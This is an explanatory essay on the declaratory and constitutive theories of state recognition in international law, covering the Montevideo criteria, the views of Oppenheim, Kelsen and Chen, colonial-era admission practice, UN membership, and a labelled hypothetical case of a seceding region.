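# Declaratory and Constitutive Theories of Statehood and Recognition in International Law

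## What a state, recognition and the two theories are

International law consists mainly of rules between states, but no central authority decides which communities count as states. When colonies become independent, federations break up or provinces secede, existing governments have to decide whether to accept the new entities as states. They usually do so through recognition, an act by which one state accepts another entity as a state and undertakes to treat it as one. Lawyers have long disagreed about what that act does. According to the declaratory theory, an entity is a state once it meets the legal criteria, and recognition only acknowledges this. According to the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a legal person in international law only through recognition by existing states.

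### States as legal persons

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under a legal system. People and companies both have it in domestic law. For international law, the usual starting point is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation of Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an opinion on whether the UN could claim compensation for injuries to its agents. The judges held that the UN is an international person, meaning that it can have international rights and duties and bring claims to defend them, but that it is certainly not a state. A state has "the totality of international rights and duties recognized by international law", while an organization has only those that its purposes and functions require.

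So neither legal personality nor behaving like a state proves statehood by itself. Brownlie (1990), in *Incidence and Continuity of Statehood*, gives the example of a puppet state, which may have all the outward features of a separate legal person and still be little more than another power's agent.

The 1949 opinion also addresses whom a new legal person's status binds, which matters a good deal for recognition. The UN's members had plainly accepted its personality, but the International Court of Justice concluded that the UN could also bring a claim against a state that had never joined, because the members had created an "objective" personality and not merely one that they alone recognized. Lawyers call a status opposable to a party when that party has to respect it, so the UN's personality was opposable even to non-members. The two theories disagree largely about whether a new state's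 personality works in the same way.

Whether a community is a state matters a great deal. Green points out in *Statehood as Political Community* that a seceding community normally takes people and natural resources from its parent state (the state it is leaving), along with rights over the adjoining sea and airspace. It also gains formal equality with every other state and a claim to its own territorial integrity. Green uses Crimea as an example, since a lawyer explaining why Russia's occupation in 2014 was unlawful has to invoke the territorial integrity that Ukraine holds because it is a state.

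### The Montevideo criteria

The definition that lawyers quote most often comes from the International Conference of American States' *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), better known as the Montevideo Convention after the city where delegates signed it. Article 1 lists four things that a state should have in order to count as "a person of international law":

- "a permanent population": people live there on a lasting basis. The article sets no minimum number, and individuals may come and go.
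- "a defined territory": there is a core area that the community holds. Its borders need not be free of dispute.
- "government": some authority actually runs the place. Lawyers speak here of effectiveness, meaning actual control of a territory and its population by a government. The article does not ask whether that government is democratic.
- "capacity to enter into relations with the other states": the entity can conduct its own foreign affairs without another state's permission, so many lawyers read this as a requirement of independence. A province in a federation may have everything else on the list and lack this.

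The last item requires the capacity for relations with other states, not actual relations. If it required other governments to have agreed to deal with the would-be state, recognition would become a condition of statehood, and the list would no longer be an alternative to the constitutive theory.

Only seventeen states, all in the Americas, are parties to the convention. Its influence elsewhere rests on the view, found in the textbook chapter *International Legal Personality*, that Article 1 restates criteria already established by long usage. But Article 1 leaves much undefined. Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, regretted in a formal reservation that the conference had no time to define its "fundamental terms", and the article does not contain the words "independence" or "sovereignty". Kilibarda (2024), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, doubts that the definition has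 helped resolve contested cases, since governments ignore some of the criteria and invoke others as it suits them.

### Recognizing a state and recognizing a government

Recognition has no fixed form. A government may issue a declaration, agree to exchange ambassadors, or send congratulations on independence day. An act counts as recognition if the government intends it to, and other governments sometimes have to infer that intention. Hersch Lauterpacht, the best-known constitutive writer of the twentieth century, held that only a few acts justify the inference: concluding a bilateral treaty, formally opening diplomatic relations, and probably authorizing a foreign consul to work (Crawford, 2019, *Recognition of states and governments*). Negotiating with an entity does not imply recognition, nor does joining a multilateral treaty to which it also belongs.

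"Recognition" can also mean accepting a government, which is different from recognizing a state. The state is the legal person, and the government normally represents it. When rebels seize a capital, foreign governments may refuse to deal with them but still accept that the country remains a state with the same territory, treaties and debts. Refusing to recognize the state itself goes further, because it puts in doubt whether a legal person exists to hold rights at all.

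A country can recognize other states without formally recognizing their governments. In 1980 the British government announced that it would stop recognizing governments, partly because others kept mistaking recognition for approval, but it continued to recognize states. It has not kept strictly to this policy. During the conflict in Libya, it certified that it regarded the National Transitional Council as the country's government, which gave the council access to Libya's accounts in English banks. Mexico had adopted a similar policy in 1930 with the Estrada doctrine, which Crawford cites as the model for accepting whatever government is in control.

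Silence or refusal is harder to interpret than recognition. Crawford relies on a classification by the lawyer Colin Warbrick, who found five possible meanings in a bare statement that one state does not recognize another. The government may (1) be taking no view, (2) accept that the entity is legally a state but withhold relations for purely political reasons, (3) think recognition would be unlawful or premature, (4) believe that a treaty or custom forbids recognition, or (5) believe that the UN Security Council has forbidden it. Only the third is a definite denial of statehood.

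### What each theory claims

Under the declaratory theory, the law gives an entity legal personality once it has a population, a territory, a government in control, and independence, without requiring anyone's consent. A foreign government that later recognizes the new state acknowledges a position in fact and law that already exists. Statehood on this theory is a matter of law as well as fact. Brownlie insists that the law itself lays down the criteria, though some early writers, among them the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, wrote as if statehood were a bare fact.

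Constitutive writers claim, at most, that recognition creates a state's legal personality. They distinguish the state as a political and material entity, which may have existed for years, from the state as a subject of international law. Textbooks and students often reduce the theory to the claim that recognition creates the state itself. That version is easy to ridicule, because recognition cannot produce a population or a police force, and Kilibarda knows of no author who holds it. Green's summary of the theory, that recognition establishes "statehood", is accurate so long as "statehood" means the legal status.

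In its extreme version, the constitutive theory makes an entity's legal personality depend on each existing state's decision to recognize it, so the entity can be a legal person for some governments and not for others. In milder versions, personality depends on recognition by many states or by the UN, or states have legal duties when deciding whether to recognize an entity.

Scholars disagree about how far apart the two theories are. Nicholson and Grant (2020), in *Theories of state recognition*, hold that the theories differ radically about the legal significance of recognition, and trace the dispute to broader questions about whether international law is an objective system and whose will it serves. Kilibarda thinks many writers in the two camps are closer than they look, because some declaratory writers, when pressed, would still require recognition before a new state could exercise its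 rights against a particular other state. Kilibarda also calls the declaratory view the more influential today. Green doubts that this is, or ever was, true of English-language scholarship.

### Four questions inside one dispute

Writers on recognition often conflate four separate questions: whether the entity exists before recognition, whether it has rights then, whether other states must recognize it, and whether they may do so early.

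Under both theories, a community can have people, land and a working government before any other state recognizes it. The theories differ mainly over when it acquires the rights of a state. Under the declaratory theory, it has those rights as soon as it meets the criteria for statehood, while under the constitutive theory it has them only once it is recognized.

Neither theory implies a duty to recognize. Lauterpacht combined a constitutive theory with a legal duty to recognize any community that qualifies for statehood. Crawford, who favors the declaratory theory, denies that any government has to announce recognition or exchange ambassadors. But even he finds a duty to "recognize" in the limited sense that a government runs a legal risk if it ignores the basic obligations of state relations towards an entity that bears the marks of statehood.

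Lawyers call recognition premature when a government gives it before the entity meets the criteria for statehood, and they treat it as a wrong against the parent state. A declaratory writer can explain the wrong easily, because the territory still belongs to the parent and the recognizing government is treating it as someone else's. A constitutive writer needs a further rule to limit the power to recognize. Kilibarda thinks such rules exist, but that they only forbid recognition in certain situations and do not regulate its effect.

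### An invented case

Suppose a region of two million people, called Orvia, declares independence. Its government collects the taxes, staffs the courts and commands the only armed force. The parent state still claims the land but has had no officials there for three years. State A recognizes Orvia and sends an ambassador. State B, a neighbour, refuses to recognize it. On either theory, A must now treat Orvia as a state, so the remaining questions are about B.

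May B invade? On the declaratory theory it may not. Orvia became a state when it met the criteria, and the ban on using force against other states protects it whatever B thinks of it. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) points the same way: it uses the word "State" "without prejudice to questions of recognition", so B could not take its attack outside the definition merely by observing that it had never recognized the victim. (A careful lawyer for B might reply that "without prejudice" leaves the question open and does not answer it.)

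On the extreme constitutive theory, B owes Orvia none of the duties that states owe one another. Invading without the parent state's consent would still be unlawful, because for B the land is the parent's territory. The theories therefore differ in practice when the parent invites B in. A constitutive lawyer would then treat B's intervention as help against an internal revolt, and Orvia would have only the protections that do not depend on statehood, such as the laws of war. It might also invoke self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status, if its inhabitants qualify as a people with that right. A declaratory lawyer would say that the government inviting B no longer has any title to the land.

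Whether B may ignore Orvia's treaties depends on the treaty. Orvia's trade agreement with A does not bind B under either theory, because a treaty binds only its parties. B and Orvia have no bilateral treaty, and B can refuse to negotiate one. The theories differ over a multilateral treaty that both have joined, such as one on air safety. A declaratory lawyer would hold B to the treaty in its dealings with Orvia, provided that Orvia was eligible to join and did so validly. A constitutive lawyer would allow B to say that the treaty creates no relations between B and Orvia.

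The two theories differ on whether B, which does not recognize Orvia, may seize Orvia's property. Suppose Orvia's treasury has an account at a bank in B's capital. Under the declaratory theory, the money belongs to a state, so B must respect the immunity that protects foreign state property. If B confiscates the money, it wrongs Orvia, which can bring a claim. Under the constitutive theory, B does not wrong Orvia by taking the money, and might freeze the account or release it to the parent state.

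B's courts could well reach the result that the constitutive theory implies, whichever theory is right. Where judges follow the executive's advice, as Crawford describes, an unrecognized state cannot claim immunity or sue. US courts ordinarily refuse to let an unrecognized state assert a right to property in the United States. On the declaratory theory, such a ruling might be correct under domestic law and still put B in breach of its international duties.

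Under the constitutive theory, if Orvia is not a legal person for B, it is also hard to see how B could accuse Orvia of breaking duties that states owe one another, for example after shells land on B's side of the border. Brownlie objects that the theory would let a state contract out of its duties to another simply by declining to recognise it.

If Orvia's government held only its capital while the parent state's army controlled the rest, the declaratory lawyer would switch to B's side. Orvia would not yet meet the criteria for statehood, so B would be right to refuse recognition, and A would have wronged the parent state by recognizing Orvia too soon. For the extreme constitutive lawyer, the loss of territory need not matter, because Orvia would still be a legal person for A, which has recognized it, but not for B, which has not.

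### What counts as evidence

No legislature lays down the answer, so lawyers argue from a standard list of sources. Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* requires the Court to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, with judgments and scholarly writing as subsidiary means of determining the rules. According to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), custom requires a general practice among states and proof that states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Lawyers have to establish each separately.

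A treaty is the clearest evidence but also the narrowest, because it binds only its parties. Articles 3 and 6 of the Montevideo Convention support the declaratory theory, but to apply them to other states, a lawyer has to show that their wording codified an existing custom, helped one to form, or gave rise to one later. UN resolutions have a similar limit. The 1974 definition of aggression, for example, can be evidence of custom but cannot create it alone.

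Governments often grant or refuse recognition, but this practice is very hard to interpret. Kilibarda finds that few governments publish any view of what recognition does, and that successive governments of one state may mean different things by it. A refusal is consistent with either theory unless the government explains it. Even a consistent pattern of refusals would not by itself show that governments believe an unrecognized entity has no rights.

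International judgments carry weight because courts must base their decisions on reasons, but they too are only a subsidiary means of determining the law. In Kilibarda's reading, most international bodies also seem to avoid taking a position on recognition. National courts are more willing to take one, and their judgments count both as state practice and as a subsidiary means of determining the law. But judges in many countries defer to the executive on foreign relations, so a ruling may reflect little more than government policy. Crawford considers it unjustifiable to cite such cases in support of the constitutive theory.

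That leaves scholarly writing, which can organize the rest but cannot settle a point on which scholars disagree. Green shows that they can agree on the facts and still disagree about the theories. In the 1990s Somalia often had no effective government but remained recognized, while Somaliland, which had declared independence from it in 1991, was relatively calm but unrecognized. Gérard Kreijen called the Somali situation a nail in the coffin of the declaratory theory. Crawford and Rowan Nicholson treat Somaliland as an exception to a rule that otherwise stands. Green concludes that more such facts will never decide between these views, and that lawyers also have to ask which rule would be more justifiable. Kilibarda instead concludes from the same disagreement that general international law may contain no rule on whether recognition is declaratory or constitutive.

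## The case that recognition makes a state a legal person

International law has no legislature that could impose duties on states, so constitutive writers conclude that states owe one another only the duties they have agreed to. A new state would bring existing states new duties, because they would have to respect its borders, grant its envoys immunity and keep out of its internal affairs. Constitutive writers argue that existing states owe a new state these duties only once they have accepted it. On this view, they accept it by recognizing it, so its legal personality begins with recognition.

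### Oppenheim's argument from consent

The best-known version of this argument is in Lassa Oppenheim's *International Law. A Treatise* (1912). Oppenheim, a German-trained professor at Cambridge, held that the law of nations rests on the common consent of "civilised" states. He concluded that being a state does not by itself make a community a member of the "Family of Nations", his name for the group of states among which international law applied. The oldest European states belonged because the law had grown up between them through custom and treaties. All other states needed recognition: "A State is and becomes an International Person through recognition only and exclusively." Before recognition, in his view, a state might exist, but it had no status in international law.

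Many writers of the time thought that a new state joined the Family of Nations as soon as it came into existence. Oppenheim rejected this view for three reasons. First, he argued, no new state has a right to recognition, and no existing state has a duty to grant it. Second, he wrote, everyone agrees that a new state cannot claim a member's rights before it is recognized. Third, if new states became members automatically, recognition would serve no purpose.

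These reasons are weaker than they look, so Oppenheim's case depends mostly on consent. A declaratory lawyer can accept that governments may withhold recognition and still hold that the new state has rights against them. Whether a state has rights before recognition is what the two sides dispute, so Oppenheim cannot treat it as agreed. He had also just reported his opponents' view of what recognition does, which is to open official relations and supply evidence that the state exists.

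The argument from consent also has a gap, because states can consent to a general rule in advance. If they have accepted a custom that gives rights to any independent community with a working government, they have already agreed that new communities of that kind will have those rights, much as someone who joins a club under its rules accepts members who will join later. To defend the theory, a constitutive writer has to show that states accepted no such custom and kept the decision for themselves in each case. This requires evidence of what states have done and believed, because the idea of consent alone cannot establish it.

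Oppenheim expected recognition to come fairly easily. A government could give it tacitly and could not refuse it forever without harming its own interests. Once it had recognized a state, it could not withdraw recognition. But because he regarded recognition as a policy decision, he allowed governments to attach conditions. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the powers recognized Bulgaria, Montenegro, Serbia and Romania on condition that they imposed no religious disabilities on their subjects. A state that broke such a condition would keep its legal personality, but the recognizing powers could intervene to make it comply.

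### Kelsen's argument from fact-finding

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher, argued for a constitutive view without relying on consent. Kelsen (1941), in *Recognition in International Law*, blamed much of the confusion about recognition on the use of one word for two entirely different acts. Kunz (1950), in *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's "Recognition in International Law"*, explains the distinction. Political recognition is a government's willingness to have relations with the new state, which it may give or refuse as it likes. Legal recognition is a finding that the community meets international law's requirements for a state. Kelsen held that legal recognition makes the community a legal person.

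According to Kunz, Kelsen reasoned that law cannot deal with "naked facts", but only with facts that a competent authority has established by a legal procedure. For example, a prison may not hold someone as a murderer merely because he killed, since a court has to find first that he did. International law has no court or registry with the general task of finding that a community is a state, so each existing state has to make the finding for itself. Until it does, the community is not a state in its legal relations with that state.

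The two versions differ over bargains like those struck at Berlin. *Zeitschriftenschau (1942)*, a German digest of journal articles, lists the impossibility of conditional recognition among the subjects of Kelsen's article. This follows from his premise, because a government can find that Romania has or lacks a territory and an effective government, but it cannot make that finding conditional on Romania treating religious minorities fairly. Such promises could belong only to the political act.

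Kunz recalls that in books of 1921 and 1925 Kelsen still held that recognition was merely declaratory, because an entity became a state in law by meeting the conditions that international law set for statehood. Kunz, who considered himself one of Kelsen's intellectual heirs, attributes the change to pure logic and denies that state practice supports the later view.

The logic is also open to question, because courts often confirm legal facts that already existed. When a judge rules that a borrower owes money, the debt normally dates from the loan, although the lender needed the ruling before bailiffs could collect. Similarly, a new state might have rights from the start even if it needs a finding before anyone acts on them. Kelsen also held that states have the power to recognize but no duty to, so a community could meet every requirement and wait indefinitely for a finding. Lauterpacht tried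 to solve this problem by arguing that states have a duty to recognize a community that meets the requirements.

### How a European legal system admitted outsiders

Eighteenth-century writers had little need for a constitutive theory of recognition. Craven (2010), in *Statehood, Self-Determination, and Recognition*, describes how Christian Wolff and Vattel compared states to individuals in a state of nature, who have natural rights before anyone sets up a government over them. On that view, a state exists whether or not others recognize it, and they have to deal with it. The American jurist Henry Wheaton still wrote in the nineteenth century that a state is a state "because it exists".

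Wheaton divided sovereignty in two. A new state could govern its own people without recognition, but it needed the acceptance of other states to take a full part in the "great society of nations". Craven connects this division with a change in how lawyers understood international law. They were giving up natural law, which in principle covered all of humanity, and looking for rules in the custom and consent of governments. The governments they studied were European or had grown out of European colonies, so the lawyers had to explain how these rules could apply to the Ottoman Empire, Japan or an African kingdom.

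They explained admission by a "standard of civilization," under which outsiders could enter once their institutions resembled European ones closely enough. Oppenheim listed three conditions: the applicant had to be a civilized state in constant contact with the members, it had to agree to follow international law, and the existing members had to agree to receive it.

The Ottoman Empire was the first major test of this view. In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War, five European great powers and Sardinia admitted it to the advantages of European public law. It is hard to say what this changed, since the empire had made treaties with European governments for centuries. *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* quotes Travers Twiss, an English jurist, arguing in 1876 that Europe had already received the empire as an equal by accepting its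 ambassadors. James Lorimer, a Scottish professor, thought instead that the powers had recognized a "phantom State". Admission also did not bring equal treatment. Foreigners in the empire still had exemptions from its courts under treaties known as the capitulations, and Oppenheim called the empire's membership anomalous more than half a century later.

Japan faced similar restrictions. Western consuls there tried cases against their own nationals, on the ground that local courts could not be trusted. The Japanese government remade its laws, courts and administration on Western models, and treaties signed from 1894 onwards ended consular jurisdiction in 1899. The English jurist John Westlake had called such jurisdiction a "badge of imperfect membership", and Craven treats its removal as the moment Japan became a full member. Oppenheim also gave weight to the war with China, after which he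 counted Japan among the great powers. Legal reform and military success came too close together to tell from Japan's admission which persuaded the Europeans.

Oppenheim wrote that Japan's example proved that the admission of China, Persia and Siam depended "entirely upon their own efforts". This is hard to reconcile with his third condition, which also required the consent of the existing members. China's later experience fits that condition better than it fits his claim about effort. In 1926 an international commission acknowledged China's legal reforms but still asked for more before foreigners would give up their privileges.

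In Africa the same reasoning had harsher results. From the early 1880s, European governments and companies made many treaties with African rulers, who purportedly accepted protection or ceded their sovereignty. Craven points out that these treaties posed a problem for lawyers. If the rulers had no legal status, they had nothing to cede and the treaties were worthless. But if they had the same status as European sovereigns, European governments could not treat their land as open to appropriation.

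According to *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought*, Westlake made government the test of civilization. He held that peoples without a government of the required kind could not understand a transfer of sovereignty and so could not consent to one. On this view, the claims of Portuguese jurists, who relied on cessions from African rulers, failed, and title went to whichever European power actually set up an administration. Yet Westlake praised a British treaty in which the chiefs of the Makololo promised free movement and trade for British subjects, accepted a British representative as judge of disputes, and undertook not to cede land to another power without British consent. He concluded that the Makololo were a "domestic dependent nation" inside the British Empire, so their signature could bind them to Britain without giving them any standing against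 it. He left the rights of such peoples "to the conscience of the state" that took their territory.

The constitutive theory is not solely responsible for this. A declaratory lawyer could also make civilization a criterion for statehood, and Craven reads the English jurist William Edward Hall, who leaned toward the declaratory view, as having done so. Lorimer divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage peoples, but insisted that those who qualified had a right to recognition. Oppenheim's version was vaguer about what civilization meant and, unlike Lorimer's, let existing members refuse recognition even to a civilized community. Governments had abandoned the standard of civilization by the middle of the twentieth century, and a constitutive lawyer today can do without it, but the theory still gives states the discretion that the standard used to guide.

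### Whose recognition, and how many

If recognition creates legal personality, it matters how many recognitions a community needs and whether some count for more than others. Craven observes that one or two are usually not enough, but that nobody can say exactly what would be. When he wrote, 62 states had recognized Kosovo, yet he still placed it in a "twilight zone". General international law contains no threshold of half the world's states or of all the great powers, though either would be easy to state.

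The extreme version of the constitutive theory requires no minimum number of recognitions. Oppenheim held that recognition by one state does not bind any other, so each recognition takes full effect only for the state that grants it. He expected other states to follow a great power's example once the new state was secure, but he presented this as a matter of politics, not law. Political scientists have since measured this influence. The question of how many recognitions are enough arises only for those who want recognition by some states to create a status that all states must respect.

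Constitutive theorists must also explain who recognized the first states. Oppenheim exempted these original members from the need for recognition because they had gained their place through the gradual growth of custom and treaties. A critic can ask why a community that trades, negotiates and exchanges envoys today should not gain its place in the same way. The best reply is that such dealings are tacit recognition now and were then, and that the first states recognized one another in this way over several centuries. This reply makes the theory consistent, but it also makes recognition less like a decision and more like a habit, so it is difficult to say on what day a state that nobody ever formally admitted became a legal person.

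### A state for some and not for others

Wheaton openly accepted that a new state's status could differ from one government to the next. Until recognition became universal, the new state could exercise its external sovereignty only towards governments that had recognized it. Kunz calls it absurd for the same entity to exist and not exist at the same time.

A state can be a legal person for some states and not for others without contradiction, because constitutive writers take legal personality to consist of rights and duties towards particular others. Someone can be a creditor of one neighbour and not of another without existing only in part. Treaties routinely produce similar patterns, since two states may owe each other duties that neither owes to a third.

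Constitutive writers can add that relative status is normal where no central authority exists. Inside a country, a registry settles for everyone whether a company exists, but no equivalent body does this for states. Hall conceded that existing states "must be allowed to judge for themselves" whether a community has the marks of a state. Craven considers this the strongest ground for the constitutive view, because someone has to apply the criteria. When Israel declared independence in 1948, the United States recognized it within hours, at least de facto. Britain refused, Kunz reports, because it thought Israel did not yet meet the basic criteria for an independent state. No court had the power to settle that disagreement for every state, and Kelsen would have said that each government's finding was valid for its own state.

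This explains well why governments act on different views, but it does not show that all the views are legally correct. Two neighbouring states may disagree about where their border runs, with no court able to hear the case, and each will patrol the line it believes in. Lawyers still say that at least one government is mistaken, even if nobody can make it admit the mistake. To show that statehood is different, a constitutive writer needs a further reason, such as Oppenheim's premise about consent or Kelsen's about facts, and both are contestable.

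The comparison with treaties is also limited. States choose their treaty partners, so treaty duties naturally bind some pairs of states and not others. But duties such as the ban on aggression are supposed to protect a state even from governments that would never have chosen to deal with it. State B's difficulty in holding the invented Orvia to a state's duties has a real parallel. Craven says it was never clear whether the Arab states that refused to recognize Israel before 1993 thought that it did not exist as a state or only that it should not. If they thought it did not exist, they would also have had to accept that Israel owed them no duties as a state under the treaties it had joined.

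### Whether an unrecognized community may be annexed

The most serious objection is that, if a community has no rights before it is recognised, a stronger neighbour seems free to take its land. Kunz calls this the argument of a "legal vacuum". Oppenheim acknowledged that "discretion, and not International Law" governed how members treated states outside the Family of Nations, and he described the resulting practice as often "arbitrary and barbarous". He thought Christian morality ought to restrain members, but he could point to no legal rule that did.

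His position was less exceptional in 1912 than it would be now. International law then allowed states to go to war and keep what they conquered, so recognition gave even a full member only limited protection. The objection became much more serious once states outlawed aggressive war, because membership now carried a right that an unrecognized community would lack.

One reply is that the danger rarely lasts, because governments need to deal with whoever controls a territory and soon recognize the new state. Lauterpacht made a similar argument, which Kunz dismissed as a political prediction where a legal answer was needed. A better reply is that the parent state's title still protects the land, as it did in Orvia's case, but that protection ends when the parent gives up its title. Kunz points out that many new states became independent with their parent's consent, among them India, Pakistan,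 Burma and the Philippines. If a neighbour had refused to recognize Burma the day after Britain left, then on the extreme theory neither Burma nor Britain would have had title against that neighbour.

As a remaining option, a modern constitutive lawyer can accept that the ban on force and the right of self-determination protect an independent population before recognition, and that recognition adds the rest of a state's rights. This position is much more humane and probably closer to what most governments now accept, but it makes a large concession. If a state can have a duty not to invade a community it has not accepted, then duties towards newcomers do not always require individual consent, and the lawyer has to explain why the other duties still do.

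Chen, a declaratory writer of the early 1950s, made the related argument that consistent supporters of the constitutive theory would have to deny that international law is binding at all. This goes too far against Oppenheim, who held that states could not withdraw their consent at will once they had given it. It does not apply to Kelsen, because he derived the need for recognition from the way law establishes facts, not from the will of states. It has force against the extreme version of the theory, where it amounts to Brownlie's objection about contracting out of duties.

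### Admission to the United Nations

A single collective decision would remove several of these difficulties by settling whose acceptance counts and how large a majority is needed, and by giving the new state the same status for all members from the same day. Admission to the United Nations comes closest to this. Craven calls it the "definitive seal" on a claim to independence, as for Eritrea in 1993.

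Under Article 4 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly admits new members on the recommendation of the Security Council. The Assembly needs a two-thirds majority, and any of the Council's five permanent members can block a recommendation. This procedure fits both constitutive arguments well. Every member accepted Article 4 when it joined, so even a member that votes against an applicant has already agreed to owe it the duties of the Charter if it is admitted. The UN also comes close to providing the competent authority and legal procedure that Kelsen found missing from international law.

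Article 4 of the UN Charter gives less support to the constitutive theory. It opens membership to "peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out, so an applicant must already be a state. In a 1948 advisory opinion on the conditions of admission, the International Court of Justice listed statehood as the first of five requirements. The judges added that all five are subject to the organization's judgment, which a follower of Kelsen could take as support. But the UN may reject an applicant that is clearly a state because it doubts the applicant's peaceful intentions, so a rejection need not be a finding about statehood.

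UN members have not always been independent states. India was a founding member in 1945, two years before British rule ended, and so were Ukraine and Byelorussia, which were then republics of the Soviet Union. As original members, they did not have to be admitted under Article 4, but they still held seats in the General Assembly before they were independent.

The two Koreas are the hardest case for the view that UN admission creates legal personality. Both were founded in 1948 but joined the UN only in September 1991. The Soviet Union vetoed South Korea's application in 1949 and again in the 1950s, while North Korea's applications failed to win the Security Council's support. During those 43 years each had a government, an army and a territory. South Korea made a treaty of alliance with the United States, and North Korea made treaties of alliance with the Soviet Union and China. When North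 Korean forces invaded the South in 1950, the Security Council called on UN members to help South Korea, a non-member, repel the attack. It would be very strange to hold that disagreement among the great powers kept both Koreas from being legal persons for all that time.

A defender of the constitutive theory can reply that the two Koreas were legal persons before they joined the UN because many governments had recognized them individually. That is a fair answer, but it makes personality relative again, since each Korea was then a legal person only towards the states that recognized it. UN admission becomes one way to acquire personality towards many states at once, rather than a condition of having it.

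Admission to the UN does not replace individual recognition. In 1950 the UN Secretariat advised that a member could vote to seat a government without thereby recognizing it. Several Arab members refused to recognize Israel for decades after it joined in 1949. An outvoted member has to treat the new member as a party to the Charter, but it need not send an ambassador or conclude any other treaty with it. The two Koreas also treated admission and recognition as separate. In an agreement of December 1991, three months after they joined the UN together, they described their relationship as a special one on the way to unification, not as one between states.

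## The case that meeting the criteria is enough

Declaratory writers such as Crawford argue that one state cannot, by its own judgement, remove rights or competences that international law has given to another. If a community gains legal personality by meeting the criteria, a state that withholds recognition changes only its own relations with that community. This argument depends on a law that existing states cannot set aside case by case, and declaratory writers have proposed different sources for that law.

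### From natural rights to legal criteria

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), Emer de Vattel held that a nation which governs itself, without depending on a foreign power, is a sovereign state with the same natural rights as any other. Craven reads this definition as an attempt to describe, as neutrally as possible, the many kinds of political community in eighteenth-century Europe. Vattel was not designing a test for new states.

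Later lawyers dropped natural rights and needed another basis. Craven finds an early sign of this change in William Edward Hall's treatise of 1895, which almost never uses the word "sovereignty" for relations between states. Hall wrote instead of "personality", a term familiar from the domestic law of limited companies. A company can sue because the law gives that capacity to any properly formed company. On the same model, international law gives a community the rights of a state once it meets the criteria, whereas for Vattel the state came before the law.

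Craven reports that Crawford, in an earlier book, described a state as "a legal status attaching to a certain state of affairs" under certain rules, not a fact in the way that a chair is a fact. Kelsen's objection that facts have no legal effect by themselves therefore does little to weaken this version of the theory, because its supporters agree with him. They add that a general rule gives the facts their legal effect without any action by foreign governments.

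The origin of that rule is harder to explain. States make international law, and on this theory international law decides which communities are states, so the first states cannot have got their status from it. Craven compares this with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's argument that the force that founds a legal order cannot have been lawful under it. But constitutive writers face the same problem in explaining the first states. A legal system can also adopt a rule for new members after it has begun to operate, as a country can pass its first nationality law long after it has inhabitants.

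### Chen's defence of the theory

Chen's *The International Law of Recognition* (1951) is one of the fullest defences of the declaratory theory. He traced the dispute to the question of whether states are the source of international law or are subject to it. He argued that if a state can withdraw its consent to a rule whenever it likes, the rule is not law. If it cannot, at least one rule binds it whether or not it agrees, so consent is not the foundation of the system.

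Chen added that, in practice, lawyers ask whether a custom is generally accepted, not whether each state has agreed to it. For example, Latin American governments rejected the rule that every state owes foreigners a minimum standard of treatment, but international tribunals still applied it to them. This shows that international law could give rights to new states without every existing state's agreement, but Chen needed other arguments to show that it does.

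One of Chen's arguments came from the laws of war. Rebels who controlled territory could set up prize courts to rule on captured ships, and other states respected their decisions. Chen found it perplexing that, under the constitutive theory, such a community should have these rights while the outcome was in doubt and lose them once it won. A constitutive writer can answer that these rights also came from recognition, because foreign governments had recognized the rebels as belligerents. Chen denied this because he thought belligerent rights followed from the fact of organized war. The argument will therefore persuade only people who already share his view of belligerency.

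His argument from the forms of recognition is stronger. Governments often recognize a new state by signing a treaty with it or exchanging ambassadors, and both acts require two parties with legal capacity. If the new state had no capacity before recognition, it is hard to see how it could have signed the treaty that recognized it. A constitutive writer could reply that signing the treaty both creates and exercises the capacity, but this looks like an assumption made only to save the theory.

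Chen also pointed out that, if status exists only between pairs of states, the new state has to recognize the old ones as well. In 1822 an agent of Colombia offered to recognize every other government in return for recognition of his own, which was a logical proposal under the constitutive theory. Chen asked what international society two communities would have joined if they recognized each other but nobody else recognized either of them.

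### Claims against unrecognized states

Someone must be responsible for what happens in a territory, even if its government has little international support. Chen describes a choice that the British Foreign Secretary George Canning faced in the 1820s, when Spain had lost control of its American colonies. Britain could hold Spain responsible for acts that Spain could no longer prevent, or hold the new governments responsible. Canning chose the new governments. But this was part of his reason for recognizing them, so the episode does not show what they owed Britain before recognition.

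Legal claims against an entity by governments that still refuse to recognise it are better evidence. Crawford considers such claims quite common and cites certain Arab states, which long invoked humanitarian and human rights law against Israel while refusing to recognise it. A government that accuses an entity of breaching a state's duties seems to accept that the entity has those duties. It would be odd for the entity to owe that government a state's duties but have none of a state's rights.

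How much this proves depends on the duty in question. The laws of war also bind armed groups that are not states, so a complaint about the treatment of prisoners does not imply that the accused party is a state. A complaint under a treaty that only states can join comes much closer to implying it.

In 1932 the government of Manchukuo, which Japan had set up in north-eastern China, created a commission to settle foreign claims. By the end of 1933 it had paid seven countries, including Britain, France and the United States. None of the seven had recognized Manchukuo, and taking the money did not commit them to regarding it as a state. Practice of this kind shows that whoever controls a territory may have to pay for damage done there, but it does not by itself show that the payer has all the rights of a state.

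### What the American treaties and the 1936 resolution establish

Declaratory writers also rely on texts, above all Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention: "The political existence of the state is independent of recognition by the other states." Constitutive lawyers can accept that sentence, because Oppenheim, a constitutive writer, also thought that a state might exist before recognition. The rest of the article is harder for them to accept because it gives a state rights even before recognition. These include the right to defend its integrity and independence, limited only by the rights of other states under international law.

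Under Article 6, recognition "merely signifies" that one state accepts the personality of another, with all the rights and duties that international law determines. This most naturally means that the personality already exists. Together the two articles are good evidence that the governments at Montevideo held the declaratory view.

The Montevideo Convention binds only its parties. A community that has just declared independence is not a party, so it has to rely on customary international law. The convention also does not specify who decides whether a community has met the criteria in Article 1.

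The Charter of the Organization of American States, signed at Bogotá in 1948, has articles that match these two. It repeats the sentence on political existence almost word for word and lists what a state may do before recognition: defend itself, organize itself as it sees fit, legislate, administer its services and determine the jurisdiction of its courts. The charter binds the organization's members, including Argentina, Peru and Uruguay, which signed the Montevideo Convention but never ratified it. The charter has no force as a treaty outside the Americas.

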